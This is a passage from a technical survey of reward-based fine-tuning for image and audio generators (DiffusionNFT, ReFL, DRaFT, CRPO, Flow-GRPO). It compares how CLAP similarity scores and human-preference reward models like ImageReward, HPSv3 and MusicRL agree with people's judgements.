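
The clip function cuts off values outside the range from −1 to 1, and Z sets the scale. An average image has a weight of 0.5. Next, the method combines the current network's velocity prediction, v_new, with the prediction of the network that generated the images, v_old:

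v⁺ = (1 − β)·v_old + β·v_new

v⁻ = (1 + β)·v_old − β·v_new

The positive prediction, v⁺, moves with the new network, and the negative prediction, v⁻, moves the opposite way. If v is the true velocity between the noise and the generated image, the loss is

r·‖v⁺ − v‖² + (1 − r)·‖v⁻ − v‖²

For a single pixel with v_old = 1.0, v = 1.2 and β = 1, both predictions start at 1.0 and the loss is 0.04 for any r. If training moves v_new to 1.1, v⁺ rises to 1.1 and v⁻ falls to 0.9. For a good image with r = 1, the loss drops to 0.01, so training keeps moving v_new towards 1.2. For a bad image with r = 0, the loss rises to 0.09, so training moves v_new down towards 0.8 instead. At r = 0.5 the two terms balance and v_new stays at 1.0.

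The choice of Z determines whether this method also amplifies small gaps. Zheng and colleagues suggest a global standard deviation, taken over all prompts instead of one group. If this standard deviation is 0.2, the widely spaced rewards in the table above become weights of 0, 0.25, 0.75 and 1. The tightly clustered ones become roughly 0.496, 0.499, 0.501 and 0.504, which barely move the generator. Dividing by each group's own spread causes the amplification, so developers can avoid it and still use scores.

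After each round of training, the weights of the model that generates the images move part of the way towards the newly trained weights. Copying the new weights in full gave fast early progress but made training unstable, while very small updates made training slow. When Zheng and colleagues removed the negative term, the reward collapsed almost at once. This differs from language models, where training only on good outputs is a strong baseline.

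In the DiffusionNFT paper's head-to-head tests, the method trained 3 to 25 times as fast as Flow-GRPO. It reached 98% on the GenEval object benchmark within about 1,000 training steps, whereas Flow-GRPO took more than 5,000 to reach 95%. DiffusionNFT also started from 24% because it doesn't use classifier-free guidance, which raises the same base model's score to 63%. The finished generator doesn't need guidance either, so each sampling step takes one network pass instead of two.

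These tests used automatic scores rather than human judgements, but the method has spread. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) uses it to train two current image generators, and *MeanFlowNFT* (2026) adapts it to generators that predict an average velocity.

### ReFL and DRaFT: following the reward's gradient

Flow-GRPO and DiffusionNFT use information about which pictures scored higher, but not about what raised their scores. If the reward model is a neural network, backpropagation can supply more detail. This standard method of training networks works backwards through a calculation to find the gradient, which measures how each weight affects the result. Here it runs from the score through the reward model to the picture, then through the generator. *Generative Diffusion Modeling* (2024), a practical handbook,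 sorts reward-based training methods by whether they use this gradient.

Reward feedback learning (ReFL) was an early method of this kind. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, introduced it together with the reward model of that name. They first checked when a picture's quality becomes visible during 40 sampling steps. Up to about step 15, the predicted final images all scored low. From about step 30, good and bad ones were easy to tell apart. ReFL therefore works as follows:

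1. Starting from noise, the generator runs to a randomly chosen step among the last ten without tracking gradients.
2. It takes one more step with gradients and jumps straight to a prediction of the finished image.
3. ImageReward scores this prediction, and backpropagation adjusts the generator to raise the score.
4. Separate updates on ordinary captioned pictures hold the generator back, because it otherwise overfits quickly.

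Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) introduced DRaFT in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*. They scored the finished image and backpropagated through all 50 sampling steps. To fit this into memory, they trained only small add-on matrices, known as LoRA weights, and recomputed intermediate results instead of storing them.

Backpropagating through every sampling step worked, but gradients grew explosively over long chains of steps. Clark and colleagues got better results by backpropagating through only the last K steps, and K = 1 gave the most reward for a given amount of computation. Training through the last step alone still changed the whole process because the add-on weights act at every sampling step. Another variant, DRaFT-LV, adds fresh noise to the finished image several times and combines the resulting gradients, which roughly doubled the learning speed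 with about 10% more computation.

Xu and colleagues found that training through only the last denoising step was very unstable and gave bad results, so ReFL picks a random step. But Clark and colleagues found that training through only the last step worked slightly better than ReFL. They trained only the small LoRA weights, which may have made their runs more stable.

DRaFT was more than 200 times as fast as DDPO, an earlier reinforcement-learning method, at training a generator to score highly on an automatic predictor of aesthetic quality. But DDPO is older than Flow-GRPO and DiffusionNFT, so this figure doesn't show how large the gap is today.

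### Do gradients make exploitation easier?

There is a good argument that methods using a reward model's gradient exploit its flaws more readily than methods that only see its scores. A method that only sees scores has to sample an output that exploits a flaw before it can reinforce that behaviour, whereas a gradient points directly to any small change that raises the score, sensible or not. Clark and colleagues demonstrated this deliberately by training a generator so that an image classifier would label its pictures of bears, dogs and mice as cats. The animals kept their shapes but gained cat-like textures, which were enough to produce the wrong label.

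Ordinary rewards also caused problems. When Clark and colleagues trained on the aesthetic score, the images improved at first, then collapsed into near-copies of one high-scoring picture. Randomly disabling up to 95% of the aesthetic predictor's units during training didn't prevent the collapse. Training on CLIP similarity raised the CLIP score, but image quality eventually declined.

Generators trained only on reward scores, without the reward model's gradients, fail in much the same way. When Liu and colleagues ran Flow-GRPO without the KL penalty, different starting noise produced nearly identical pictures. Their reward was PickScore, a model trained on people's choices between images. The dark and oversaturated images in the Pref-GRPO experiments also came from a method that uses only scores. With DiffusionNFT, Ban and colleagues found that the reward kept rising while the actual quality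 soon levelled off and then fell.

A comparison by Xu and colleagues even suggests the opposite. They trained the same base model with several methods, all using ImageReward, and asked people to rank the results. People preferred ReFL's images to the base model's in 58.8% of comparisons. RAFT repeatedly fine-tunes a generator on its own highest-scoring images and uses no gradient from the reward. Its win rate against the base model fell from 49.9% after one round to 30.9% after two and 21.0% after three. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of gradients, because ReFL also trained on real pictures, while RAFT kept training on its own outputs, which may have hurt its results.

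On this evidence, exploitation doesn't require gradients, but they probably bring it on sooner, since a method that raises the score faster also gets faster to the region where the score is misleading. It's still unclear whether gradients make exploitation worse at a given score, because none of these studies trained the same generator with and without them, stopped both runs at the same reward, and had people compare the pictures.

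### What each method needs

| Method | Signal it accepts | New samples during training | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO | Pairs from people or any other ranker | Optional | Four network passes per pair |
| Flow-GRPO | Any score | Required | Generating groups of images, then training on their stored steps |
| DiffusionNFT | Any score | Required | Generating groups of images; training needs only the finished ones |
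| ReFL and DRaFT | Scores with a gradient | Required | Generating images, plus memory for backpropagation through the reward model and generator |

Diffusion-DPO is the only one of these methods that can learn directly from a fixed set of human choices. The others need scores for many newly generated images. Zheng and colleagues used 48 prompts with 24 images each, or 1,152 images, in every round of training. People can't score images at that rate, so these methods depend on an automatic proxy.

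A fixed set of pairs shows the mistakes of the model that produced it, but the trained generator soon makes different ones. Liu and colleagues tested this by scoring groups of images and using the best and worst of each group as a DPO pair. DPO did better when they updated the model that generated the images every 40 steps than when they kept using the original one. Flow-GRPO beat both versions on PickScore and the object benchmark. One likely reason is that it learns from all 24 images in a group, while DPO used only two. Flow-GRPO's own developers ran the comparison, and DPO was hard to tune, with training collapsing when β was too small.

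ReFL and DRaFT accept the fewest kinds of reward, but some other rewards can be adapted to work with them. Clark and colleagues rewrote JPEG compression so that gradients could pass through it, then trained a generator to make pictures that compress well. If a reward can't be rewritten, a neural network can be trained to approximate it. The survey *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) describes LaSRO, which does this for generators that need only one or two steps. The generator is then trained using the gradient of this approximation, so any errors in the approximation add to those of the original reward.

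## Text–audio similarity as the ranker

The cheapest training signal for text-to-audio has been the CLAP score, which measures how closely a clip matches its prompt. Anyone can download a trained CLAP model and score 100,000 clips without hiring a listener. But CLAP was trained to match sounds with captions, not to choose the better of two generated clips.

### A shared space for captions and sounds

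CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from pictures and their captions, and CLAP applies the same method to sound. Each has two encoders, one for text and one for images or sound. An encoder turns its input into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers. Training CLAP moves a sound's embedding towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. Sounds and descriptions end up in one shared space (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating Group Relative Policy Optimization for Diffusion Transformer based Text-to-Audio Generation*).

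Training runs on batches of captioned clips. If a_i is the embedding of clip i and c_j that of caption j, all scaled to length 1, the loss for clip i is

−log [ exp(a_i · c_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(a_i · c_j / τ) ]

The sum covers every caption in the batch, and a small τ makes the comparison stricter. A second loss works in the reverse direction, matching each caption to its clip, and training averages the two losses. *MultiSoundGen* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of loss to match sound with video.

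Suppose a batch has three captions and τ is 0.1. If a clip's similarity to its own caption is 0.5 and its similarities to the other two are 0.2 and 0.1, the fraction is 94% and the loss is 0.07. If the similarity to its own caption is instead 0.3, the fraction drops to 67% and the loss rises to 0.41.

After training, the score for a clip and a prompt is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings:

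score = (a · c) / (‖a‖ · ‖c‖)

The CLAP similarity score ranges from −1 to 1. A given score has no fixed meaning because each trained version of CLAP (a checkpoint) has a different embedding space.

### Order and sound quality

The loss is low whenever a clip matches its own caption better than the other captions in the batch. Most of those describe different scenes, so a model can match "a dog barks, then a door slams" to its clip by detecting a dog and a door. It gains little from learning which came first. *Resonate* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) describes this as a "bag-of-words" effect, which limits how well CLAP handles timing and combinations of sounds. CLIP has a similar weakness with pictures, since "a bench left of a bear" and "a bear left of a bench" contain the same words.

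Text–audio similarity can also miss poor sound quality. A muffled, hissing recording of a dog still matches "a dog barks" better than "rain on a roof", so a similarity model can match captions well while ignoring the hiss. *MR-FlowDPO* (2025), a method for music generators, therefore uses two separate scores. It measures the match with the text using a CLAP checkpoint trained on music, and it measures noise, distortion and clarity using a predictor that rates production quality from 1 to 10.

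### BATON and Tango 2

Liao, Han and colleagues (2024) started with human judgements in *BATON*. They had GPT-4 combine two or three common sound labels into captions, such as a baby crying while waves crash. The generator TANGO then made five clips for each of 962 captions, and annotators gave yes-or-no labels to 2,763 of these clips. They rejected 28% of the clips when checking that every sound was present, and 59% when checking that the sounds came in the right order.

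A reward model built on CLAP's encoders learned to predict these labels, and fine-tuning gave more weight to clips with a higher predicted reward. Forty listeners rated the fine-tuned generator and the original TANGO on a five-point scale. On the prompts that tested order, the average rating for faithfulness to the text rose from 3.83 to 4.41, and the average rating for quality rose from 4.15 to 4.68.

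Majumder, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Tango 2*, replaced the annotators with CLAP and GPT-4. Their dataset, Audio-Alpaca, contains 15,025 preference pairs, which they made in three ways:

- TANGO made four clips from one caption. The clip with the highest CLAP score became the winner, and the other three became losers.
- GPT-4 changed the content of a caption, for example from race cars to bicycles. A clip made from the changed caption became the loser for the original one.
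- GPT-4 changed the sequence of events, for example by having a sewing machine start before a man speaks instead of after. Again, the clip made from the changed caption became the loser.

A pair stayed in the dataset only if it passed thresholds on two CLAP checkpoints. On one of them, the winner had to score at least 0.45 and lead the loser by between 0.05 and 0.35, a range that excluded near-ties and losers that were too obviously bad.

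Changing the order of events in the caption should compensate for CLAP's weakness with order, because the altered caption specifies the wrong one. But the filter partly undoes this by dropping any pair that CLAP can't distinguish. In a listening test on 50 prompts, training raised the average ratings for relevance from 3.77 to 4.07 and for quality from 3.81 to 3.99. On a separate timing benchmark, the error rate for the order of events fell only from 0.882 to 0.870.

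### CLAP-ranked preference optimisation, step by step

Audio-Alpaca is a fixed dataset. For TangoFlux, Hung and colleagues instead made new pairs as training went on. They call the method CLAP-ranked preference optimisation, or CRPO. One round works as follows:

1. The program draws 20,000 prompts at random from the 45,000 captions in the AudioCaps training set.
2. The current generator makes five clips for each prompt, or 100,000 in total.
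3. CLAP scores each clip against its prompt. The highest-scoring clip becomes the winner and the lowest-scoring one the loser, and the program discards the other three.
4. The generator trains on the 20,000 pairs for eight passes.
5. The trained generator becomes the starting point for the next round, and a frozen copy of it becomes the new reference model.

The training loss has two parts:

L_CRPO = L_DPO + L_FM

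L_DPO is the flow-matching DPO loss, and L_FM is the winner's ordinary flow-matching error, added to restrain the growth in error described earlier.

Hung and colleagues ran five rounds, and the gains had levelled off by the fifth. Unlike Audio-Alpaca, CRPO has no thresholds, so a prompt still produces a pair when its five clips are nearly the same or all bad.

### What five rounds achieved

The main evaluation used 886 captions from the AudioCaps test set. Its metrics included the CLAP score, the Fréchet distance and a measure of label mismatch. For label mismatch, a separate audio tagger estimates which sounds are present in the generated clip and in the real recording for the same caption, and KL divergence measures how much the two estimates differ.

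| Measure | Base model | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| CLAP score | 0.431 | 0.480 |
| CLAP score, captions with several events | 0.438 | 0.488 |
| Fréchet distance (lower is better) | 80.2 | 75.1 |
| Label mismatch (lower is better) | 1.22 | 1.15 |

Of these results, the rise in the CLAP score is the weakest evidence that the generator improved. Hung and colleagues ranked the training clips with one CLAP checkpoint and evaluated the generator with another from the same family. A quirk shared by the two checkpoints would raise both the training reward and the final score. The Fréchet distance and the label mismatch also improved, and they are better evidence because neither uses CLAP.

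Hung and colleagues also note that TangoFlux's lead over other generators is larger on captions with several events, and infer that it handles complex instructions better. Given the bag-of-words effect, a higher CLAP score may only mean that more of the named sounds are present, in any order.

Using new clips each round worked better than reusing the first round's pairs. With the reused pairs, the CLAP score peaked by round two, and by round five both it and the label mismatch were worse than after round one. With new clips, the CLAP score kept rising until round four. One explanation the researchers suggest is that repeatedly updating the reference model on the same pairs weakens its restraint on the generator.

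They also compared three sources of pairs by training the base model on each for a single round:

| Source of pairs | CLAP score | Fréchet distance | Label mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.431 | 80.2 | 1.22 |
| BATON | 0.437 | 80.5 | 1.20 |
| Audio-Alpaca | 0.448 | 80.0 | 1.20 |
| CRPO | 0.453 | 79.1 | 1.18 |

CRPO came out ahead on all three measures, but the comparison favoured it. Its pairs were made from TangoFlux's own clips, while the other two sets came from a different generator, TANGO. It also had more pairs than Audio-Alpaca. Human annotators chose the winners in BATON's pairs, so a CLAP score may not measure what the model learned from them. The result supports making pairs from the outputs of the model being trained, but it doesn't show that CLAP ranks clips better than people do.

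Even with L_FM in the loss, the errors on the winner and the loser kept rising while the benchmark scores improved. In a test on fixed pairs, adding L_FM to L_DPO slowed this growth and raised the CLAP score, while Fréchet distance and label mismatch stayed similar. Without L_FM, the errors began to grow faster after round three. A rising error on the winner does not by itself indicate failure, so the training loss is a poor guide to when to stop.

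### Choosing clips without training

To check whether CLAP is a useful ranker, Hung and colleagues also tried best-of-N. The finished TangoFlux made N clips per prompt, and the checkpoint that had ranked the training pairs chose one:

| Clips per prompt | CLAP score | Label mismatch | Fréchet distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.480 | 1.15 | 75.0 |
| 5 | 0.494 | 1.14 | 74.3 |
| 10 | 0.499 | 1.08 | 75.8 |
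| 15 | 0.502 | 1.11 | 75.1 |

The CLAP score was almost bound to rise, since the clips were chosen with one CLAP checkpoint and scored with a related one. The drop in label mismatch is more informative and suggests that CLAP picks clips whose sounds are closer to those in the real recording, although the mismatch was lower with 10 clips than with 15. The Fréchet distance hardly changed, which fits the view that CLAP selects for content more than for sound quality.

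The test leaves out the base model, so it doesn't measure how much of CRPO's benefit best-of-N alone would deliver. It compares TangoFlux only with Tango 2, whose best of 15 clips scored 0.473, below a single clip from TangoFlux.

### The listening test

People also compared TangoFlux with three other generators. GPT-4o wrote 50 difficult prompts, which humans then vetted. Each describes between three and six events, such as coins spilling onto a table, followed by the murmur of a tavern and the creak of a door. At least four annotators rated each clip from 0 to 100 for quality and for relevance, and the instructions for relevance asked them to consider the order of events. The researchers converted the ratings to Elo scores:

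| Generator | Quality | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| TangoFlux | 1,501 | 1,628 |
| Tango 2 | 1,419 | 1,507 |
| Stable Audio Open | 1,444 | 1,268 |
| AudioLDM 2 | 1,236 | 1,196 |

By the usual Elo formula, TangoFlux would win about 67% of comparisons with Tango 2 on relevance and 62% on quality. It would win about 58% of comparisons with Stable Audio Open on quality.

TangoFlux won on both measures when people judged its output on unfamiliar prompts. But the test didn't include the TangoFlux base model, so it can't isolate the effect of CRPO. TangoFlux also differs from Tango 2 in its architecture, training data and use of flow matching. Before any preference training, its base model had a much better Fréchet distance than Tango 2 (80.2 against 108.4), and the same differences may explain why listeners preferred TangoFlux.

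The listening test for Tango 2 did include its base model, and listeners rated the preference-trained model higher. However, in about 62% of Audio-Alpaca's pairs, the losing clip was generated from an altered caption, so CLAP's ranking was responsible for only part of the improvement.

### How well CLAP agrees with listeners

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AudioEval*, collected ratings for 4,200 clips from 24 text-to-audio systems. Three experts and three non-experts rated each clip on five qualities, including how well it matched the text. The researchers then measured how closely CLAP scores followed the ratings for text match on a test set of 420 clips. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 none:

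| Comparison | Experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Between individual clips | 0.341 | 0.386 |
| Between systems, averaged over their clips | 0.748 | 0.734 |

CLAP is thus fairly good at comparing systems but weak at comparing individual clips, because averaging over many clips cancels much of the error in single scores. This supports its continued use as a benchmark, as in *Exploring Representation Autoencoders for Text-to-Audio Generation* (2026), which measures adherence to captions with average CLAP scores. CRPO, however, relies on CLAP to compare individual clips.

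CLAP accounts for only part of the low correlation, because human raters also disagree. In AudioEval, the two panels' average ratings of individual clips correlated at only 0.37 to 0.57, depending on the quality being rated. Wang and colleagues also tested Microsoft's version of CLAP, not the one that ranked TangoFlux's clips. Li and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.472 for a checkpoint from the same family as the CLAP checkpoint TangoFlux used, but on a different set of rated clips.

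Suppose that CLAP scores and listeners' ratings both follow bell curves, and that AudioEval's correlations also hold among clips for one prompt. The clip with the higher CLAP score would then have the higher rating in roughly 61–63% of random pairs. CRPO pairs the highest- and lowest-scoring of five clips, which would raise this to about 72–75%, but roughly a quarter of its pairs would still favour the clip that listeners rated lower.

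The real share of wrong pairs could well be higher, since five clips from one generator differ less than clips from 24 systems. CLAP's mistakes also depend on the audio, so they won't simply average out, just as an object detector's won't.

### Training CLAP on listeners' ratings

If CLAP ranks clips poorly because it never learned from ratings, the natural remedy is to train it on them. The XACLE challenge, a competition to predict how well people think a sound matches a text, provided 7,500 rated pairs for training and another 3,000 for the final test. Four listeners rated each pair from 0 to 10.

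Takano and Yoshida (2026), in *SPO-CLAPSCORE*, describe the entry that came sixth. It keeps CLAP's cosine similarity, multiplied by 10 to fit the scale, and trains the audio encoder to predict ratings. Some listeners are generous and others strict, so the method first standardises each rating:

standardised rating = (rating − listener's mean) / listener's standard deviation

A 7 from a listener with a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 1 becomes −1, while a 7 from a listener with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2 becomes +1.5. The encoder therefore trains on a below-average rating from the first listener and an above-average rating from the second, although both gave the same score.

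Takano and Yoshida also trained some of their models without the ratings of listeners who often disagreed sharply with everyone else. One clip had ratings of 0, 8, 9 and 10, and the single 0 pulled its average down to 6.75. The final entry averaged the predictions of models that excluded these listeners and models that included them.

On the test set, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.614 with the average ratings, compared with 0.335 for the organisers' baseline. That baseline was a separate trained predictor, not an ordinary CLAP score, so the gap doesn't measure how much the extra training improved CLAP. AudioEval has a more direct comparison, although its two models start from different CLAP checkpoints. A CLAP model without fine-tuning had a correlation of 0.341 with experts' text-match ratings and 0.386 with non-experts', while one fine-tuned on AudioEval's ratings reached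 0.561 and 0.578.

These predictors agree much better with listeners on clips from existing systems. Neither study used its predictor as a training reward, so it is unclear whether the agreement would hold once a generator is trained to increase the predictor's score.

### CLAP as a reward for GRPO

In 2026, Gu and colleagues applied GRPO to TangoFlux. They first fine-tuned the model on more detailed captions written by a language model, then tried three rewards, separately and together:

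| Reward | CLAP score | Fréchet distance | Label mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuned model) | 0.546 | 161.9 | 1.028 |
| CLAP score | 0.565 | 171.8 | 1.060 |
| Fréchet distance | 0.553 | 157.7 | 1.090 |
| Label mismatch | 0.559 | 167.5 | 1.021 |
| All three | 0.567 | 158.8 | 1.012 |

Using CLAP as the only reward raised the CLAP score but worsened both other measures, while using all three rewards improved all three measures. Most of these differences are small compared with the reported error ranges, but the increase in label mismatch under the CLAP reward is not. The experiment had no listening test, and each reward was also one of the evaluation measures. The better captions had a much larger effect than GRPO, raising the CLAP score from 0.326 to 0.546 before GRPO began.

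The two added rewards also bring back the need for real recordings. Label mismatch requires one for every prompt, and the Fréchet distance requires a set of them.

Li and colleagues got better results with CLAP alone. They used GRPO to train their own generator, Resonate, on a CLAP reward. The CLAP score rose from 0.458 to 0.479, and a separate predictor's score for production quality rose from 5.92 to 6.06. Replacing CLAP with an audio-language model as judge gave almost the same production quality and a slightly lower CLAP score of 0.476, but a better text match according to a second audio-language model. Ten experts preferred the version trained with the audio-language model to the base model, giving them average relevance ratings of 3.83 and 3.37. They did not rate the version trained with CLAP, so the test doesn't show whether people would notice a difference between the two rewards.

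Combining CLAP with other rewards can cause the opposite problem, in which the CLAP score falls. *AV-GRPO* (2026), a method for generating sound and video together, rewards audio for quality and synchronisation as well as for its CLAP score. During training, the generator learned a shortcut that raised quality and synchronisation scores but lowered the CLAP score. To prevent this, *AV-GRPO* uses only the CLAP reward whenever a group's average CLAP score falls below a threshold.

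CRPO may also add little to a generator that has already had other preference training. In *Improving Text-to-Music Generation with Human Preference Rewards* (2026), earlier stages raised the CLAP score from 0.230 to 0.283, and a CRPO step then raised it only to 0.285. Rerunning all the stages with a different random seed gave 0.300, so changing the seed made more difference than the CRPO step.

### Real recordings as winners

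In CRPO, the winner is the best of five generated clips, but all five may be poor. Training videos usually come with a soundtrack, so video-to-audio methods can use that as the winner instead. MultiSoundGen does this to fine-tune MMAudio, an existing video-to-audio model, on about 4,400 videos. For each video, the generator makes five clips, and a model trained to match sound with video ranks them. The lowest-scoring clip becomes the loser, as in CRPO.

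Yang and colleagues compared using the original soundtrack as the winner with using the top-scoring generated clip. With generated winners, the model didn't improve significantly, and its sounds matched the videos' content less and less over five rounds. Original soundtracks gave better results for Fréchet distance, the match with the video and a measure of clarity and variety, while synchronisation was about the same. All these measures were automatic.

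The choice of ranker also mattered, even though the ranker now only picked the loser. When Yang and colleagues replaced their ranker with another model that matches sound and video, the outputs got worse with every round.

The generated winners may therefore have failed more because of the ranker than because of the clips. *V2A-DPO* (Chan, Gang and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of best and worst generated clips to train a larger version of MMAudio. The model improved, with average timing error, for example, falling from 0.44 to 0.35 seconds. The ranker combines five scores, including one from CLAP, with weights learned from people's ratings of 10,000 clips as "good", "medium" or "bad". The training data also included 2,000 human-labelled pairs. But three of the evaluation measures, including timing error, were also inputs to the ranker, so part of the gain may be specific to those measures.

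Yang and colleagues justify using the soundtrack by arguing that a video corresponds to exactly one sound, whereas a text does not. This makes recordings a riskier choice of winner for text prompts, and their sound quality can add to the risk. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned Resonate on AudioCaps recordings, the CLAP score rose slightly, but predicted production quality fell from 5.92 to 5.76, which they attribute to the recordings' uneven sound quality. If a generator already sounds cleaner than its training data, treating every recording as the winner could make it sound worse.

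## Reward models trained on human comparisons of images and music

CLIP and CLAP learn from captions, so their scores measure how well an output matches its prompt. A reward model trained on human comparisons predicts which of two outputs people would choose, whatever their reasons. Developers have built such models for images since 2023 and now have millions of votes to train them on. Public data for music are much scarcer, and listeners agree with each other less than people judging images do.

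### Three ways to score a picture

A preference model takes a prompt and a picture as input and scores the picture. It learns from people who saw two pictures for the same prompt and picked one, so its score can reflect sharpness, composition, fit to the prompt and anything else that influenced their choices. A CLIP score compares the picture with the prompt, so if the prompt is "a muddy boot on a bath mat", a blurred picture of a boot on a mat can score well. An aesthetic predictor, usually a small network trained on people's ratings of pictures, ignores the prompt and may score a picture of a sunset higher than any picture of a boot.

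Xu and colleagues compared CLIP score, aesthetic score and their own preference model, ImageReward, on 6,399 human choices between images. The image people chose had the higher CLIP score in 54.8% of cases, the higher aesthetic score in 57.4%, and the higher ImageReward score in 65.1%. Two annotators agreed with each other only 65.3% of the time, so ImageReward matched human choices about as often as annotators matched each other.

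### How choices become a score

The ImageReward team built its model in five steps:

1. They took 10,000 varied prompts from a public collection of real users' prompts, with four to nine generated pictures for each.
2. A data annotation company recruited and trained annotators, who rated every picture for fit to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, then ranked the pictures for each prompt. A written guide explained how to settle conflicts between these criteria. Inspectors checked the work and sent invalid annotations back.
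3. The team split each ranking into pairs. Four ranked pictures give six pairs, and nine give 36. Two months of work produced 136,892 pairs from 8,878 prompts.
4. For the backbone, the pretrained network beneath the scoring head, they chose BLIP, a model that relates images to text.
5. They trained the model with the Bradley–Terry loss described earlier.

Suppose the model gives the winner of a comparison a score of 0.2 and the loser 0.7. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the human choice then has a probability of 38%. Training raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's, with a strength equal to the probability the model gave to the wrong outcome, here 0.62. Once the winner leads by 2 points, the strength is only 0.12. Over many pairs, the features that distinguish winners from losers come to raise the score.

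These updates can also change the backbone. ImageReward overfitted quickly, so Xu and colleagues froze some of BLIP's layers, which improved its accuracy.

### PickScore and HPSv2

Two other models from 2023 were trained on more human choices. One of them, PickScore, comes from *Pick-a-Pic* (2023), which collected choices through a web app. A user wrote a prompt, saw two pictures and picked one, and the app then replaced the rejected picture with a new one. Users were judging pictures they had asked for themselves, without an annotation guide. A later version of the dataset has more than a million examples.

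HPSv2, from *Human Preference Score v2* (2023), was trained on 798,090 choices by annotators. Its developers gathered pictures from a wider range of sources and selected both prompts and pictures to reduce bias. PickScore and HPSv2 both keep CLIP's network but fine-tune it on human choices with a different training objective.

### HPSv3: stricter votes and a larger backbone

Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, argued that these models had learned from a narrow range of pictures, mostly made by older diffusion models. They added pictures from newer generators and 57,759 high-quality photographs, so that the quality scale would extend above what generators could produce. They used an aesthetic predictor to select the top tenth of photographs in each category, so its scoring also influenced the new data.

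Twenty professional artists first labelled 600 pairs of images, and annotators could take part only if they matched the artists' verdict on at least 16 of 20 random pairs. Between 9 and 19 people then judged each pair, and only pairs with high agreement were used for training (the paper gives the threshold as 90% in one place and 95% in another). The dataset has 1.17 million comparisons in total, including choices that Midjourney users made during ordinary use, which did not go through this process.

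HPSv3 is built on Qwen2-VL, a language model that also accepts images. It predicts a bell curve for each picture's score, with a mean and a standard deviation, and averages the Bradley–Terry probability over both curves. If the means differ by 1 and each curve has a standard deviation of 1, the better picture's chance of winning is about 68%, compared with 73% if the scores were fixed at their means. The model can therefore make a less certain prediction about a pair without changing which picture it ranks higher.

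Ma and colleagues tested the main scorers on four sets of human choices. The table gives the percentage of choices each one predicted correctly:

| Test set | CLIP | Aesthetic predictor | ImageReward | PickScore | HPSv2 | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward's | 57.1 | 57.4 | 65.1 | 61.6 | 65.7 | 66.8 |
| Pick-a-Pic's | 60.8 | 56.8 | 61.1 | 70.5 | 63.8 | 72.8 |
| HPSv2's | 65.1 | 76.8 | 74.0 | 79.8 | 83.3 | 85.4 |
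| HPSv3's | 48.6 | 59.9 | 58.6 | 65.6 | 65.3 | 76.9 |

On the three older sets, HPSv3 beats the next-best scorer in the table by only about one to two points. Its 11-point lead on the newest set comes partly from training on the same kind of data.

The backbone also matters a lot. Ma and colleagues trained CLIP and Qwen2-VL under the same conditions. On the newest set, CLIP reached 63.5%, while Qwen2-VL reached 76.3% with the ordinary loss and 76.9% with the bell curves.

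HPSv3 can also rank images. Ma and colleagues used it to choose among four generators for each prompt, then to select the best picture in each of several rounds of refinement. In a test on 100 pictures, people preferred the results to those selected with ImageReward 87% of the time.

### The Arena reward model

Ban and colleagues trained the largest of these models in 2026 on votes from Arena, the public comparison site. After they removed careless voters and low-quality prompts, about 5 million votes remained, cast between April 2025 and June 2026 on pictures from more than 100 generators. The backbone is Qwen3.6-27B, and a single linear layer turns its output into a score. During training, the researchers slightly varied each picture's brightness, contrast and saturation and added faint noise. This should make the score less sensitive to superficial properties, such as those that led to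 the dark and oversaturated pictures described earlier.

To find out whether more votes produce a better generator, they saved the reward model at several points during training and used each version to train FLUX.2-dev, alongside rubric scores. Gemini 3.5 Flash then compared the trained generator with its base model on 1,000 prompts:

| Votes seen by the reward model | Approximate number of updates | Generator's win rate over its base model |
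|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.537 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 0.607 |
| 500,000 | 500 | 0.611 |
| All (about 5.6 million in this experiment) | 5,500 | 0.642 |

The win rate rises with the number of votes, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of more data from the effect of more training. The reward model processed about 1,000 votes per update, so the version with 10,000 votes received only about ten updates. It may have done badly because it had barely been trained, and several passes over the same votes might have produced a better model. The difference between 0.607 and 0.611 is also well within the margin of error for 1,000 prompts, and each result comes from a single run.

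Which reward model did better also depended on the judge. With Gemini as judge, the generator trained with the full Arena model won 64.2% of comparisons with the base model, and the one trained with PickScore won 58.1%. With GPT-5.4 as judge, the Arena generator won 56.1% and the PickScore generator won 61.1%, even though PickScore was trained on far fewer and older votes. More votes probably help, but this experiment can't show by how much, or whether people would notice the difference.

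### MusicRL: a weak predictor that helped

The first large preference dataset for music came from users of MusicLM, a Google model that generates music from text. In *MusicRL*, Cideron, Girgin and colleagues (2024) released MusicLM through a public web app that produced two 20-second clips for each prompt and let users award a trophy to the one they preferred. The team gave users no instructions, so that their choices would reflect their overall taste. It kept only choices by users who had played both clips, which left 300,000 pairs.

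The reward model started from MusicLM's weights because a version trained from scratch did no better than chance, but it still predicted only 60% of held-out choices. That matches the 60% agreement on music mentioned earlier, which was measured by having the researchers judge 156 of the users' pairs.

The team trained MusicLM with reinforcement learning on this reward, and separately on two automatic rewards, a text–music similarity score and a predictor of listeners' ratings for sound quality. Experienced listeners then compared the results on 101 prompts, with three raters for each comparison:

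| Training reward | Win rate over MusicLM, ignoring ties |
|---|---|
| Users' choices | 74% |
| Similarity and sound quality | 83% |
| Similarity and sound quality, then users' choices | 87% |

A reward model that is right 60% of the time can still train a better generator, because some of its errors cancel out over thousands of clips. But the generator should only be trained on it briefly. It began to over-optimise the reward learned from users' choices in fewer than 2,000 training steps, whereas the other rewards took around 10,000 steps to optimise. The test may also understate the benefit of the users' choices, since selected raters with years of listening experience judged the results, rather than the app's users.

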